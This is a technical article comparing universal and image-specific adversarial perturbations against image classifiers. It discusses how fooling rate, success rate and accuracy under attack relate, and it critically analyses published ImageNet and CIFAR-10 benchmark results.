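Papers use the names of these measures inconsistently. *SAIPAS* (2025), on attacks against classifiers of radar images, uses "fooling rate" for the success rate above. In *AttackBench*, a benchmark of image-specific attacks, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compute "attack success rate" over all images, so a network with 76% accuracy yields a 24% success rate before any image is altered. In *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025), the same phrase means the share of images classified as a single class chosen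 by the attacker. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that papers differ even on whether an image must start out correctly classified to count as an adversarial example.

### One set of images, three gaps

Suppose a network labels 76 of 100 images correctly. A universal attack and an image-specific attack with the same budget then have these invented results:

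| Label before → after | Universal | Image-specific |
|---|---|---|
| right → wrong | 57 | 76 |
| right → still right | 19 | 0 |
| wrong → right | 3 | 0 |
| wrong → a different wrong label | 18 | 12 |
| wrong → the same wrong label | 3 | 12 |

The image-specific attack raises the loss for the correct label. On an image that the network already gets wrong, the loss can rise a long way without any change of label, which is why 12 wrong answers stay as they were. The three measures give:

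| Measure | Universal | Image-specific | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling rate | 78% | 88% | 10 points |
| Accuracy under attack | 22% | 0% | 22 points |
| Success rate | 75% | 100% | 25 points |

The fooling rate can even rank the attacks in the wrong order. If the image-specific attack had skipped the 24 images that the network misclassified from the start, its fooling rate would have been 76%, two points below the universal attack's, even though it turned every correct answer wrong and the universal attack left 19 correct. An attacker who wanted a high fooling rate would instead push each image away from the network's original label, whether or not that label was right. If that changed all 100 labels, the gap in fooling rate would be 22 points.

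Accuracy and success rate are easier to relate. With a for the accuracy before the attack, s for the success rate and c for the share of all images that go from wrong to right,

accuracy under attack = a(1 − s) + c

For the universal attack this is 0.76 × 0.25 + 0.03 = 0.22. If c is zero for both attacks, the gap in accuracy is a times the gap in success rate. A 25-point gap in success rate would then be a 24-point gap in accuracy on the CIFAR-10 network that Shafahi and colleagues attacked, which is 95.2% accurate, but only a 14-point gap on their AlexNet, which is 56.4% accurate on ImageNet.

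Accuracy under attack can't be calculated from the fooling rate, even when the starting accuracy is known, so published fooling rates can't be compared directly with accuracies. If a network starts at 76% accuracy and an attack has a fooling rate of 78%, the accuracy under attack could be anywhere from 0% to 46%. It is 0% if the attack changes every correct label and corrects no mistakes, and 46% if it corrects every mistake.

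Shafahi and colleagues object to the fooling rate because it can rise when a perturbation turns a wrong label into the right one. They report accuracy under attack, and had to rerun the 2017 algorithm to measure it because the original paper gave only fooling rates. The objection is sound, but in the example such corrections add only 3 points to the universal attack's fooling rate, while changes from one wrong label to another add 18. Those changes do the network's user no further harm if all wrong labels are equally bad. An advantage of the fooling rate is that it can be measured without correct labels. It also matches the definition of a universal perturbation, which requires only that the label change.

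*Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (2020) points out that the fooling rate does not depend on what the new label is, so mistaking one breed of terrier for another counts as much as mistaking a terrier for a space shuttle. Accuracy and success rate have the same limitation.

### Why the best universal attack cannot win

With a perfect attacker on each side, the universal attack can at most draw level. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, state this in terms of three risks. Let L be a loss and S the set of all perturbations within the budget, including the zero perturbation, which changes nothing. Then

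expected risk: ρ_exp = average of L(x, y)

universal risk: ρ_uni = max over v in S of [ average of L(x + v, y) ]

adversarial risk: ρ_adv = average of [ max over r in S of L(x + r, y) ]

The universal attacker chooses one v and then takes the average over images. The image-specific attacker chooses a new r inside the average, once per image. The result is

ρ_exp ≤ ρ_uni ≤ ρ_adv

For the right-hand inequality, pick any v in S. On every image, v is one of the perturbations open to the image-specific attacker, so

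L(x + v, y) ≤ max over r in S of L(x + r, y)

Averaging both sides over all images preserves the inequality, and the right side becomes ρ_adv. This holds for every v in S, including the best one, so ρ_uni ≤ ρ_adv. The left-hand inequality, ρ_exp ≤ ρ_uni, holds because v = 0 is also in S and gives exactly ρ_exp, so the best v does at least as well.

If L is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the risks are misclassification rates, or 1 minus the accuracy. The proof also works for the fooling rate or the success rate, if L is replaced by whatever the measure counts and both attackers maximise that count. The attacker who skipped 24 images was not maximising the fooling rate, so a universal attack could have a higher fooling rate without contradicting the theorem.

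The two risks differ when no single perturbation fools every image that can be fooled within the budget. Suppose the budget allows only two useful perturbations, one that fools images A and B and another that fools B and C. A universal attacker can fool only two of the three images, while an image-specific attacker can fool all three. In general, the gap at a given budget, ρ_adv − ρ_uni, is the share of images that some perturbation within the budget would fool but the best shared one does not. If each small group of images shares its own perturbation, the risk falls between ρ_uni and ρ_adv.

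Defenders can use the inequality too. They can sometimes prove that no perturbation within a given budget changes an image's label, and that proof also covers universal perturbations. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) gives an example with three images, A, B and C. A proof for A alone guarantees an accuracy of at least one third under any universal perturbation. Even if B and C are each vulnerable, defenders may still be able to prove that no single perturbation fools both. Earlier researchers improved the guaranteed accuracy by up to 12% by adding this second step.

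### Why an actual universal attack can

Nobody can compute ρ_adv or ρ_uni exactly for a large network, and actual attacks of both kinds may fall short of them. If the image-specific attack falls short by more than the universal one does, the measured gap is too small:

measured gap = true gap − image-specific shortfall + universal shortfall

Suppose that, at some budget, the best possible image-specific attack would fool the classifier on 100% of images and the best possible universal attack on 90%, a true gap of 10 points. A weak image-specific attack that succeeds on 70% falls 30 points short of the best possible, while a good universal attack that succeeds on 85% falls only 5 points short. The measured gap is then 10 − 30 + 5 = −15 points, so the universal attack appears stronger.

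FGSM usually causes such results. Dong, Fu and colleagues attacked a standard ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8. FGSM left an accuracy of 21.6%, while the basic iterative method, MI-FGSM and DeepFool each left 0.0%. With the same budget, the universal attack by Shafahi and colleagues left a Wide ResNet with an accuracy between 13% and 14%. The networks are different, so this doesn't prove that a universal attack beat FGSM, but it shows how easily one could. Carlini and colleagues, including FGSM's co-inventor Ian Goodfellow, write that FGSM "was never intended to be a strong attack".

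### The smallest budget that works

The gap can also be stated as a difference in budget. Mummadi and colleagues fix a share δ of images and look for the smallest ℓ∞ budget at which the network misclassifies at least that share:

ε_adv(δ) = smallest ε with ρ_adv(ε) ≥ δ

ε_uni(δ) = smallest ε with ρ_uni(ε) ≥ δ

Here δ is the share of images the attacker wants misclassified, whereas in the 2017 definition of a universal perturbation it was the share on which the perturbation may fail. Any budget large enough for the universal attacker is also large enough for the image-specific one, so ε_adv(δ) ≤ ε_uni(δ). The ratio ε_uni(δ)/ε_adv(δ) is the factor by which an attacker has to raise the budget to use one perturbation for all images.

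Mummadi and colleagues find ε_uni by binary search. They start with the range from 0 to 255 and run a universal version of PGD with the budget set to the midpoint. If the network misclassifies at least a share δ of the images, the search continues in the lower half, and otherwise in the upper half. Ten rounds narrow the range to about 0.25. For an ordinarily trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the search gave ε_uni(0.75) = 14.9. This is an upper bound, because a better attack might fool the same share of images with a smaller budget.

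For image-specific attacks, each image has its own smallest ε that causes a misclassification, and ε_adv(0.75) is the size at which three quarters of the images are misclassified. DeepFool searches for each image's smallest ε directly. For fixed-budget attacks such as FGSM, Dong, Fu and colleagues find it with a separate binary search for each image. Many papers report the median, which corresponds to δ = 0.5.

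Images that the network misclassifies without any attack count towards δ. To reach a misclassification rate of 75% on the network with 76% accuracy, an attacker therefore has to spoil 51 of every 76 correct answers, a success rate of 67%, assuming the attack doesn't correct any mistakes. The same δ requires a higher success rate on a more accurate network.

### The ceiling effect

A gap in fooling rate can look small because the image-specific attack has no room left to improve. The figures below are again invented, for one network and one norm:

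| Budget | Image-specific | Universal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 5% | 55 points |
| 2 | 90% | 12% | 78 points |
| 4 | 99% | 35% | 64 points |
| 8 | 100% | 80% | 20 points |
| 10 | 100% | 90% | 10 points |

At a budget of zero, neither attack changes any label, so the gap is zero. As the budget grows, the gap first widens because the image-specific attack's fooling rate rises faster. Once that attack fools every image, the gap is 100% minus the universal fooling rate. Increasing the budget further can only shrink the gap or leave it unchanged, because a larger budget still allows every smaller perturbation and so the best universal fooling rate can't fall.

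The universal attack needs a perturbation budget of 10 to reach a 90% success rate, five times the budget of 2 that the image-specific attack needs. Comparing success rates only at a budget of 10 would show a 10-point gap, which might make the universal attack seem only slightly weaker.

Results on standard networks are often in this range. Shafahi and colleagues observe that earlier universal attacks on ImageNet used an ℓ∞ budget of 10, while an image-specific budget of 2 is often enough to degrade an ordinary network considerably. On ResNet-56, the basic iterative method and MI-FGSM both reduced accuracy to 0.0% at a budget of 8, so they looked equally strong even though the perturbations they needed differed. Their median smallest perturbations were 0.002 and 0.003 on the 0–1 scale, or about 0.5 and 0.8 on the 0–255 scale, so the test budget was roughly ten or more times what a typical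 image required.

A curve of success against budget avoids the problem because it shows both the gap in success at every budget and the gap in budget at every level of success. Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the curve until the attack reaches 100% success. Dong, Fu and colleagues give another reason to draw the whole curve. When they compared two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the one with the higher accuracy at a budget of about 13 had the lower accuracy at about 38.

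### A graph that is easy to misread

A graph in the 2017 paper by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues seems to contradict the inequality. It shows fooling rates on CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network, for perturbations with ℓ2 norms from 0 to 10,000. At a norm of 2,000, the universal perturbation fools 85% of the validation images. The curves labelled as adversarial perturbations from DeepFool and FGSM are much lower at comparable norms, and a reader could easily mistake them for measurements of how strong image-specific attacks are.

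For each curve, the researchers picked one image at random, computed a perturbation for it, scaled that perturbation to the desired norm and added it to all the other images. The curves measure how well a perturbation made for one image works on others, not how well it works on its own image. It works badly on others, as do random vectors, which fool the classifier on only 10% of images at a norm of 2,000. The comparison supports the researchers' point that a universal perturbation exploits something many images have in common.

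DeepFool is intended to compute a new perturbation for every image, and used that way it would give a very different curve. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues put √d · ‖r‖₂ at about 20,000 for most ImageNet images, where d is the number of pixel values and ‖r‖₂ is the distance from the image to the nearest decision boundary. With d at around 150,000, √d is about 390, so the distance is roughly 50. The image-specific curve would therefore rise steeply at about one fortieth of the norm at which the universal perturbation reaches 85%.

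### What a fair comparison requires

Both attacks must target the same trained network, since two trained copies of one architecture may differ in how easily they are fooled. Both must also be tested on the same images, and the universal attacker must not have used those images to compute v. Otherwise the score would partly reflect how well v fits them in particular. The image-specific attacker sees each test image because that is the advantage under study.

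The norm, the budget and the measure also have to match, and both attacks have to be optimized for that measure. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) tests both kinds of attack on ImageNet networks and reports yet another measure, the fall in accuracy as a percentage of its starting value. In the 100-image example, that fall is 71% for the universal attack and 100% for the image-specific one, a gap of 29 percentage points.

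How well an attack was tuned is the hardest condition to check from outside. Cinà and colleagues scored attacks by how close they came, across all budgets, to the smallest perturbations found by any tested attack. On ImageNet under the ℓ∞ norm, one implementation of APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size, scored 97% and another, with a different default loss, scored 39.1%. An attack's name is therefore weak evidence of its strength. Carlini and colleagues suggest checking that doubling the number of steps no longer raises the success rate, that a larger budget does raise it, and that an iterative attack beats a single-step one. The same checks make sense for universal attacks, where the number of training images matters too.

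Carlini and colleagues also recommend combining several attacks image by image, counting a success on an image if any of them fools the classifier. The universal perturbation v can be one of those attacks, in which case the measured gap can never be negative. If PGD fools the classifier on 95 images out of 100 and v fools it on 80, including 2 where PGD failed, the image-specific attacker's score is 97, because that attacker could have used v on those 2 images.

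## The gap on ImageNet

Few studies run both kinds of attack on the same ImageNet networks, and fewer still give both the same budget. Çağatan and colleagues ran the most attacks, with 18 image-specific and 16 universal settings on each network. Their averages suggest a small gap, but the universal attacks probably had about ten or more times the budget of FGSM and PGD. Two older studies measure the gap better, though they ran far fewer attacks.

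### Thirty-four attacks on a ResNet-50

Çağatan and colleagues tested whether self-supervised networks resist attacks better than supervised ones. They attacked seven self-supervised ResNet-50 networks and one supervised ResNet-50, all trained on the same 1.28 million images. A supervised network learns from labelled images, while a self-supervised network first learns to represent images without labels, for example by giving two crops of one photograph similar representations. A linear classifier, trained with labels, then assigns each representation to one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

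The supervised network is the standard network in this comparison, and it labels 76.1% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly. *Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, by Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, gives its accuracy under every attack. The table sorts both kinds of attack, universal and image-specific, from strongest to weakest and lists ε as printed in the supplement.

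| Image-specific attack | Accuracy left | Universal attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| EADEN | 0.00% | FG-UAP | 1.89% |
| C&W | 0.02% | SSP | 9.43% |
| PGD, ε = 1, 40 steps | 0.28% | 2017 algorithm (DeepFool) | 13.67% |
| PGD, ε = 1, 20 steps | 0.37% | GD-UAP, one image | 25.27% |
| Square | 0.87% | L4A-fuse | 26.01% |
| PGD in ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | 1.90% | L4A-base | 26.73% |
| FGSM, ε = 1 | 12.18% | L4A-ugs | 34.27% |
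| Pixle | 23.21% | GD-UAP, no data | 36.01% |
| PI-FGSM | 28.64% | Fast Feature Fool, one image | 40.57% |
| PGD, ε = 0.25, 20 steps | 35.26% | Fast Feature Fool, no data | 42.49% |
| PGD, ε = 0.25, 40 steps | 35.39% | PD-UAP | 46.79% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.25 | 38.83% | Fast Feature Fool, mean and spread | 53.45% |
| DI-FGSM | 51.43% | STD | 56.16% |
| TI-FGSM | 62.16% | GD-UAP, mean and spread | 59.60% |
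| Jitter | 62.75% | ASV | 64.28% |
| TAP | 68.98% | UAPEPGD | 71.26% |
| SPSA | 69.48% | | |
| OnePixel | 73.27% | | |

Several of the image-specific attacks were designed for something other than doing the most damage within a budget. Carlini and Wagner's attack, C&W, and its relative EADEN search for the smallest perturbation that works. DI-FGSM, TI-FGSM and TAP were designed to transfer to other networks, which can make them weaker on the network they were computed for. Square, SPSA, Pixle and OnePixel are black-box attacks, and OnePixel can change only one pixel.

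Among the universal attacks, SSP, STD and the three L4A attacks disturb the network's internal features. ASV is the early attack based on singular vectors. Fast Feature Fool, GD-UAP and PD-UAP can work without any images, although some versions use one image or the mean and spread of the dataset's pixel values.

### What the averages mean

Çağatan and colleagues average the accuracies for each kind of attack, getting 31.4% for image-specific attacks and 38.0% for universal ones. Clean accuracy is 76.1%, so these are relative falls of 59% and 50%. Judged by these averages, universal attacks would be only 6.6 percentage points weaker.

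The gap depends heavily on which attacks are averaged. OnePixel lowers the network's accuracy by less than three points, and four other image-specific attacks also leave accuracy above 60%. Without those five, the average accuracy under image-specific attacks falls to 17.6%. Two universal attacks, ASV and UAPEPGD, also leave accuracy above 60%, but removing them only lowers the universal average to 33.7%. Excluding all seven attacks widens the gap from 6.6 points to 16.

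The averages are reversed for a small vision transformer trained with MoCo v3, a self-supervised method. Image-specific attacks left 30.4% accuracy on average, and universal attacks left 26.3%. But 20-step PGD, an image-specific attack, left 0.00%, while the best credible universal attack left about 0.7%, so the averages don't show that universal attacks are stronger on this network.

The UAPEPGD result is especially odd because this attack replaces DeepFool in the 2017 algorithm with an enhanced form of PGD, which should make it stronger. Ban and Dong (2022) found that it was stronger in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*. They computed perturbations on a self-supervised ResNet-50 and tested them on versions of it fine-tuned for ten other datasets. UAPEPGD produced an average error rate of 69.3%, compared with 55.2% for the 2017 algorithm. Çağatan and colleagues used Ban and Dong's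 code for their universal attacks, but on the supervised ResNet-50, UAPEPGD left 71.3% of images correctly labelled, compared with 13.7% for the 2017 algorithm. It seems more likely that the settings were unsuitable than that the method is weak.

Comparing the best attacks makes more sense, because an attacker who could run FG-UAP would have no reason to run UAPEPGD. FG-UAP left 1.9%, and PGD at ε = 1 left 0.3% or 0.4%, depending on the number of steps. The gap is about 1.5 points, provided the two attacks had the same budget.

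### The two kinds probably had different budgets

The supplement lists ε for FGSM and PGD without units. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, ε = 1 would let the attacker replace any image with any other, and ε = 0.25 would be a budget of 64 on the 0–255 scale. A standard ResNet-50 could not keep 35% accuracy under PGD with that budget.

*Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (Benz, Ham and colleagues, 2021) reports attacks on a ResNet-50 that also has a clean ImageNet accuracy of 76.1%. With an ℓ∞ budget explicitly given as 1 on the 0–255 scale, FGSM left 10.6% of the test images correctly labelled and PGD left 0.5%. Çağatan and colleagues report similar figures at ε = 1, 12.2% and 0.4%, so their ε = 1 is almost certainly one step on the 0–255 scale. That makes their ε = 0.25 a quarter of a step, which is smaller than the difference between two neighbouring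 values in an ordinary image file.

The ℓ2 budget of 0.5 must be on the 0–1 scale, so the supplement's column of ε values mixes two scales. In tests by Benz and colleagues, DeepFool needed an average ℓ2 norm of 0.287 on the 0–1 scale to fool ResNet-50. A budget of 0.5 on that scale (about 128 on the 0–255 scale) is consistent with the 1.9% accuracy that PGD left, while 0.5 on the 0–255 scale would have had almost no effect.

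PGD also seems to have underperformed at the smaller budget. Going from 20 to 40 steps didn't help, and either version beat FGSM by less than four points. The step size may be the cause. The documentation of torchattacks, the library that Çağatan and colleagues used for image-specific attacks, gives a default step of 2 on the 0–255 scale for one version of PGD. With a budget of 0.25, every such step would overshoot the limit, and the projection would move pixel values from one extreme of the allowed range to the other. Benz and colleagues found a larger gap with a budget of 0.3, where PGD reduced accuracy to 13.7% and FGSM to 36.9%.

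Çağatan and colleagues don't state a budget for the universal attacks. Ban and Dong's default is 0.05 in ℓ∞ on the 0–1 scale, or 12.75 on the 0–255 scale. Ban and Dong didn't test FG-UAP, so Çağatan and colleagues may have run it with its inventors' budget of 10. The results also suggest budgets of about this size. When Shafahi and colleagues ran the 2017 algorithm on two other networks with a budget of 10, accuracy fell to between 36% and 41%, so a budget of 1 could hardly have reduced it to 14% in Çağatan and colleagues' tests.

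If so, FG-UAP used ten to thirteen times the budget of PGD and still left slightly more images correctly labelled. Neither the 1.5-point gap nor the 6.6-point gap between the averages measures the difference in strength at equal budgets.

### The same attacks on other networks

The unequal budgets matter less when comparing networks, as long as every network is tested with the same attacks and settings. The next table gives the accuracies of all eight ResNet-50 networks and seven vision transformers. The FGSM and PGD columns are for ε = 1, with 40 steps for PGD. The two columns for universal attacks are for the unstated budget.

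| Network and training method | Clean | FGSM | PGD | 2017 algorithm | FG-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised | 76.13% | 12.18% | 0.28% | 13.67% | 1.89% |
| ResNet-50, Barlow Twins | 71.20% | 18.11% | 1.19% | 13.23% | 4.34% |
| ResNet-50, BYOL | 74.57% | 13.47% | 0.50% | 20.25% | 1.83% |
| ResNet-50, DINO | 75.28% | 5.66% | 0.14% | 15.18% | 2.30% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo v3 | 74.57% | 15.53% | 0.82% | 24.25% | 3.08% |
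| ResNet-50, SimCLR | 68.90% | 8.84% | 0.20% | 23.72% | 1.03% |
| ResNet-50, SwAV | 75.27% | 6.35% | 0.14% | 8.59% | 2.17% |
| ResNet-50, VICReg | 71.26% | 18.11% | 1.20% | 13.22% | 1.95% |
| Small transformer, MoCo v3 | 73.21% | 0.32% | 0.17% | 1.15% | 0.72% |
| ViT-B, MoCo v3 | 76.66% | 13.21% | 1.05% | 2.19% | 1.37% |
| Small transformer, DINO | 76.95% | 0.97% | 3.84% | 8.56% | 3.51% |
| ViT-B, DINO | 77.99% | 22.17% | 8.36% | 8.50% | 6.79% |
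| Small transformer, DINOv2 | 81.33% | 6.05% | 0.25% | 12.24% | 1.29% |
| ViT-B, DINOv2 | 84.42% | 14.16% | 0.69% | 20.24% | 1.59% |
| Transformer, MAE | 83.58% | 41.61% | 1.92% | 28.99% | 1.55% |

The 2017 algorithm left between 1% and 9% on the four transformers trained with MoCo v3 or DINO, compared with 15% and 24% on the ResNets trained by the same methods. But it left 12% to 29% on the DINOv2 and MAE transformers, so the training method matters at least as much as the architecture. FG-UAP's results varied much less, from 0.7% to 6.8% across all 15 networks.

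On three of the transformers, FG-UAP left slightly less accuracy than 40-step PGD. The universal attack had ten times the budget, so it could do better even if the image-specific attack was working properly. With equal budgets, this result would cast doubt on the image-specific attack.

A few of the transformer results look like errors in the runs. On the small DINO transformer, PGD left 0.00% accuracy after 20 steps but 3.84% after 40, and even single-step FGSM left lower accuracy than 40-step PGD. ASV, one of the weakest attacks on every ResNet, left exactly 0.10% on all seven transformers. A network that gave every image the same label would also score exactly 0.10% on a test set with 1,000 equally common classes. The identical results suggest that the perturbation broke the computation, for instance by producing invalid numbers, or that it exceeded the budget.

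The averages again depend on how well the attacks suit each network. Çağatan and colleagues conclude that DINO's ViT-B resists universal perturbations better than its ResNet, with an average fall in accuracy of 38% compared with 44%. But the average includes three versions of Fast Feature Fool, an earlier attack designed for convolutional networks such as ResNets, and these lower the transformer's accuracy by less than one point. The 2017 algorithm lowered the transformer's accuracy more than the ResNet's, and FG-UAP lowered it less.

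Comparisons among the ResNets are safer, and they show that training can change a network's vulnerability to universal attacks more than its vulnerability to image-specific ones. The original MoCo network lost 77% of its accuracy on average under the universal attacks, while MoCo v3 lost only 36%. Under the image-specific attacks, MoCo v3 lost 54%, and the overall figure for the original MoCo implies a loss of about 66%. The universal attacks were therefore stronger than the image-specific ones against the original MoCo but weaker against MoCo v3. Çağatan and colleagues credit most of the early improvement to an extra non-linear layer during training. However, they used only public copies of the networks, which differ in several respects, so the cause is uncertain.

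### Generators for both kinds of perturbation

Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, compared the two kinds of attack at the same budget. The generator in their method, GAP, makes a universal perturbation from a fixed random pattern, or an image-specific one from the image itself. Both versions scale the generator's output in the same way:

r = f(z) · min(1, ε / ‖f(z)‖∞)

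Here z is the random pattern or the image, f is the generator and r is the perturbation. The training losses are also similar. The generator either raises the cross-entropy for the correct class or pushes the prediction towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

These are fooling rates on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with budgets in ℓ∞:

| Network | Universal, ε = 10 | Image-specific, ε = 7 | Image-specific, ε = 10 | Image-specific, ε = 13 |
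|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 83.7% | 66.9% | 80.8% | 88.5% |
| VGG-19 | 80.1% | 68.4% | 84.1% | 90.7% |
| Inception v3 | 82.7% | 85.3% | 98.3% | 99.5% |

At a budget of 10, the image-specific generator beats the universal perturbation by 15.6 points on Inception v3 and by 4.0 on VGG-19, but trails it by 2.9 on VGG-16. In principle, the image-specific generator can't be weaker, because it could learn to ignore the image and produce the universal perturbation every time. On VGG-16, training evidently failed to find even that solution.

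An image-specific generator is also a weaker attack than PGD. Once trained, it computes each perturbation in a single pass without using the target network's gradient for the new image, so it must rely on what it learned from other images. On VGG-16, it left 17.7% of images correctly labelled at a budget of 10, which would be a poor result for an iterative attack on a standard network. The comparison by Poursaeed and colleagues is fair in its norm, budget, dataset and measure, but it probably understates what an image-specific attack could do on the two VGG networks.

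The gap is much wider when the attacker wants one particular wrong label. Poursaeed and colleagues trained generators for ten randomly chosen target classes on Inception v3, again at a budget of 10. On average, the universal perturbations moved 52.0% of images into the target class, and the image-specific ones moved 89.1%. The two experiments may not have used the same ten classes, but both included "knot" and "teapot". The universal and image-specific rates were 63.6% and 95.0% for "knot" and 62.2% and 90.6% for "teapot", a gap of around 30 points in each case.

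An untargeted universal perturbation can send different images to different wrong classes, whichever are close, but a targeted one must move every image to the same class, including images that start far from it. A targeted image-specific attack must also reach that class, but it can use a different perturbation for each image.

### From one image to a whole class

Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, started from an image-specific attack on VGG-16 and removed its dependence on the image in two stages, keeping the ℓ∞ budget at 10 throughout.

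Their starting point treats the network as linear around the current image, as DeepFool does, and takes one full step towards the nearest boundary:

r = ε · sign( ∇f_t(x) − ∇f_l(x) )

Here f_l is the logit of the current class and f_t is the logit of the class with the nearest boundary. This attack succeeded on 99.43% of ImageNet images. Gupta and colleagues then replaced the gradient of the nearest class with the average gradient of all the other classes, so the attack no longer needed a target class for each image. The success rate fell only to 96.23%.

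The last stage removed the network's non-linear activation functions and replaced each maximum operation with an average. The resulting network is entirely linear, so its gradients are the same for every image. The formula then gives one perturbation per class without training images or repeated optimisation. This attack fooled the original network on 46.00% of images.

Nearly all of the 53-point loss came in the last stage, when the perturbation stopped depending on the image. Sharing one perturbation can't explain all of that loss, because the last stage also replaced VGG-16 with a crude linear substitute. Optimised universal perturbations do far better on VGG-16 at the same budget, even though each one has to work on images from all 1,000 classes. The image-specific attack's measured rate on VGG-16 is 99.43%, about 21 points above the 2017 algorithm's and one point above FG-UAP's, although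 the copies of the network and the test settings may differ.

### Eight networks under PGD and a universal attack

Benz and colleagues come closest to a fair test on modern networks. They compared ResNets, vision transformers and MLP-Mixer on an ImageNet-compatible set of images from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. Like a vision transformer, MLP-Mixer divides an image into patches, but combines them with fully connected layers.

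Each network was tested against a universal perturbation computed on that network, with an ℓ∞ budget of 10, and against 20-step PGD with budgets up to 3. Both results are the share of images that the network mislabels under attack, including those it also mislabels without the attack.

There is no PGD result for a budget of 10, but PGD with a budget of 3 already caused misclassification on at least 99.4% of images for every network, so a larger budget could add at most 0.6 percentage points to the gap.

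The next table puts these results beside those of Poursaeed and colleagues. The VGG and Inception rows come from their generators and show fooling rates, or target rates where marked. The other rows come from Benz and colleagues and show misclassification rates. Universal attacks have an ℓ∞ budget of 10 in every row. The image-specific budget is 10 for the generators and 3 for PGD.

| Network | Image-specific | Universal | Gap in points |
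|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 80.8% | 83.7% | −2.9 |
| VGG-19 | 84.1% | 80.1% | 4.0 |
| Inception v3 | 98.3% | 82.7% | 15.6 |
| Inception v3, targeted | 89.1% | 52.0% | 37.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 100% | 93.7% | 6.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 91.9% | 8.1 |
| ResNet-18, extra data | 99.6% | 91.2% | 8.4 |
| ResNet-50, extra data | 99.4% | 87.1% | 12.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.9% | 93.9% | 6.0 |
| ViT-L/16 | 100% | 84.8% | 15.2 |
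| Mixer-B/16 | 100% | 98.6% | 1.4 |
| Mixer-L/16 | 99.4% | 98.9% | 0.5 |

The "extra data" ResNets were trained on a very large collection of images with hashtags before being trained on ImageNet. The two transformers also had extra training data, so both groups differ from the ordinary ResNets in training data as well as architecture.

For ResNets and vision transformers, the gap ranges from 6 to 15 points. Nearly all the variation comes from the universal attack, because PGD's success rate is at its ceiling on every model. That ceiling also makes the gap look smaller than it would at a lower budget. Model size seems to matter as much as architecture. The gap for ViT-L/16 is more than twice that for the smaller ViT-B/16, whose gap is almost the same as ResNet-18's.

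Using one perturbation for all images hardly weakens attacks on the MLP-Mixer networks, and Benz and colleagues found no clear explanation for this. Universal perturbations computed on any of the other networks, including the ResNets, also made both Mixers misclassify more than 95% of images, and the rate barely depended on the source network. Mixers may have a general weakness to perturbations of this kind, but such uniform rates could also come from a fault in the test. Replication by other researchers would help settle the question.

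Stronger universal attacks would shrink some of these gaps. Ye and colleagues report that FG-UAP, published a year later, reached fooling rates of 96.4% on ResNet-50 and 95.4% on ResNet-18. If an image-specific attack fools nearly every image, as PGD did in Benz and colleagues' tests, the gap on ResNet-50 would be about four points instead of eight. This is a rough estimate because the two studies used different measures and test images.

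Vision transformers were more robust to the same attack. FG-UAP fooled DeiT-Ti on 92.5% of images and DeiT-S on 83.5%. These rates are about 3 and 13 points lower than those for the similarly sized ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, respectively. Image-specific attacks don't show a comparable drop on transformers when the attacker has the weights. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) reports accuracies below 6% under PGD and MI-FGSM, and 0% under C&W and APGD. So on some transformers a gap of around 15 points remains at a budget of 10, even with one of the best universal attacks.

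## The gap on CIFAR-10, MNIST and other datasets

CIFAR-10 allows a cleaner comparison than most on ImageNet. Shafahi and colleagues ran universal attacks on a wide residual network from Mądry and colleagues, who had already attacked it with two image-specific methods, FGSM and PGD. Both groups used an ℓ∞ budget of 8 and measured accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images. The network had no defence and labelled 95.2% of those images correctly when not attacked.

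### Between FGSM and PGD

The table lists the attacks on this network from weakest to strongest. "Averaged loss" is the universal attack by Shafahi and colleagues.

| Attack | Kind | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged loss, plain gradient ascent | universal | 42.6% |
| FGSM | image-specific | 32.7% |
| FGSM after a small random step | image-specific | 25.1% |
| 2017 algorithm | universal | 20.0% |
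| Averaged loss with PGD, Adam or momentum | universal | 13.1–13.9% |
| Averaged loss, strongest reported result | universal | 9.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | image-specific | 4.1% |
| PGD, 20 steps | image-specific | 3.5% |

Universal perturbations, even those from the 2017 algorithm, therefore beat FGSM on this network by a wide margin. PGD beats the best universal result by 5.7 points and the other well-optimised runs by about 10. Shafahi and colleagues don't explain why the best universal result is 4 points better than those other runs, but they describe it as coming from their strongest attack, so it may have run for longer.

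The true gap is probably a little larger, because PGD seems not to have found some perturbations within the budget. Mądry and colleagues also trained a second copy of the network from a different random start, computed seven-step PGD perturbations on it, and added them to the first network's input images. This reduced the first network's accuracy to 0.0%. An attack computed on a copy should normally be weaker than one that uses the target's own gradients, so 3.5% is unlikely to be the lowest accuracy an image-specific attack can reach. If the lowest is 0.0%, the gap to the best universal result is 9.2 points.

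### How a single step can lose

FGSM has the advantage of knowing the image, but its single step goes wrong wherever a slope changes sign before the edge of the budget. Two pixel values are enough to show that such a step can even lower the loss. Suppose that changing them by r₁ and r₂ changes the loss by

0.1r₁ + 0.2r₂ − 0.05r₁r₂

and that the budget is 8. At the unaltered image both slopes are positive, so FGSM moves to (+8, +8). The two linear terms add 2.4, but the last term subtracts 3.2, and the loss falls by 0.8. PGD with steps of 2 also starts towards (+2, +2). There the slope for r₁ has dropped to zero, and after one more step it is negative. PGD turns around and ends at (−8, +8), where the loss has risen by 4.0.

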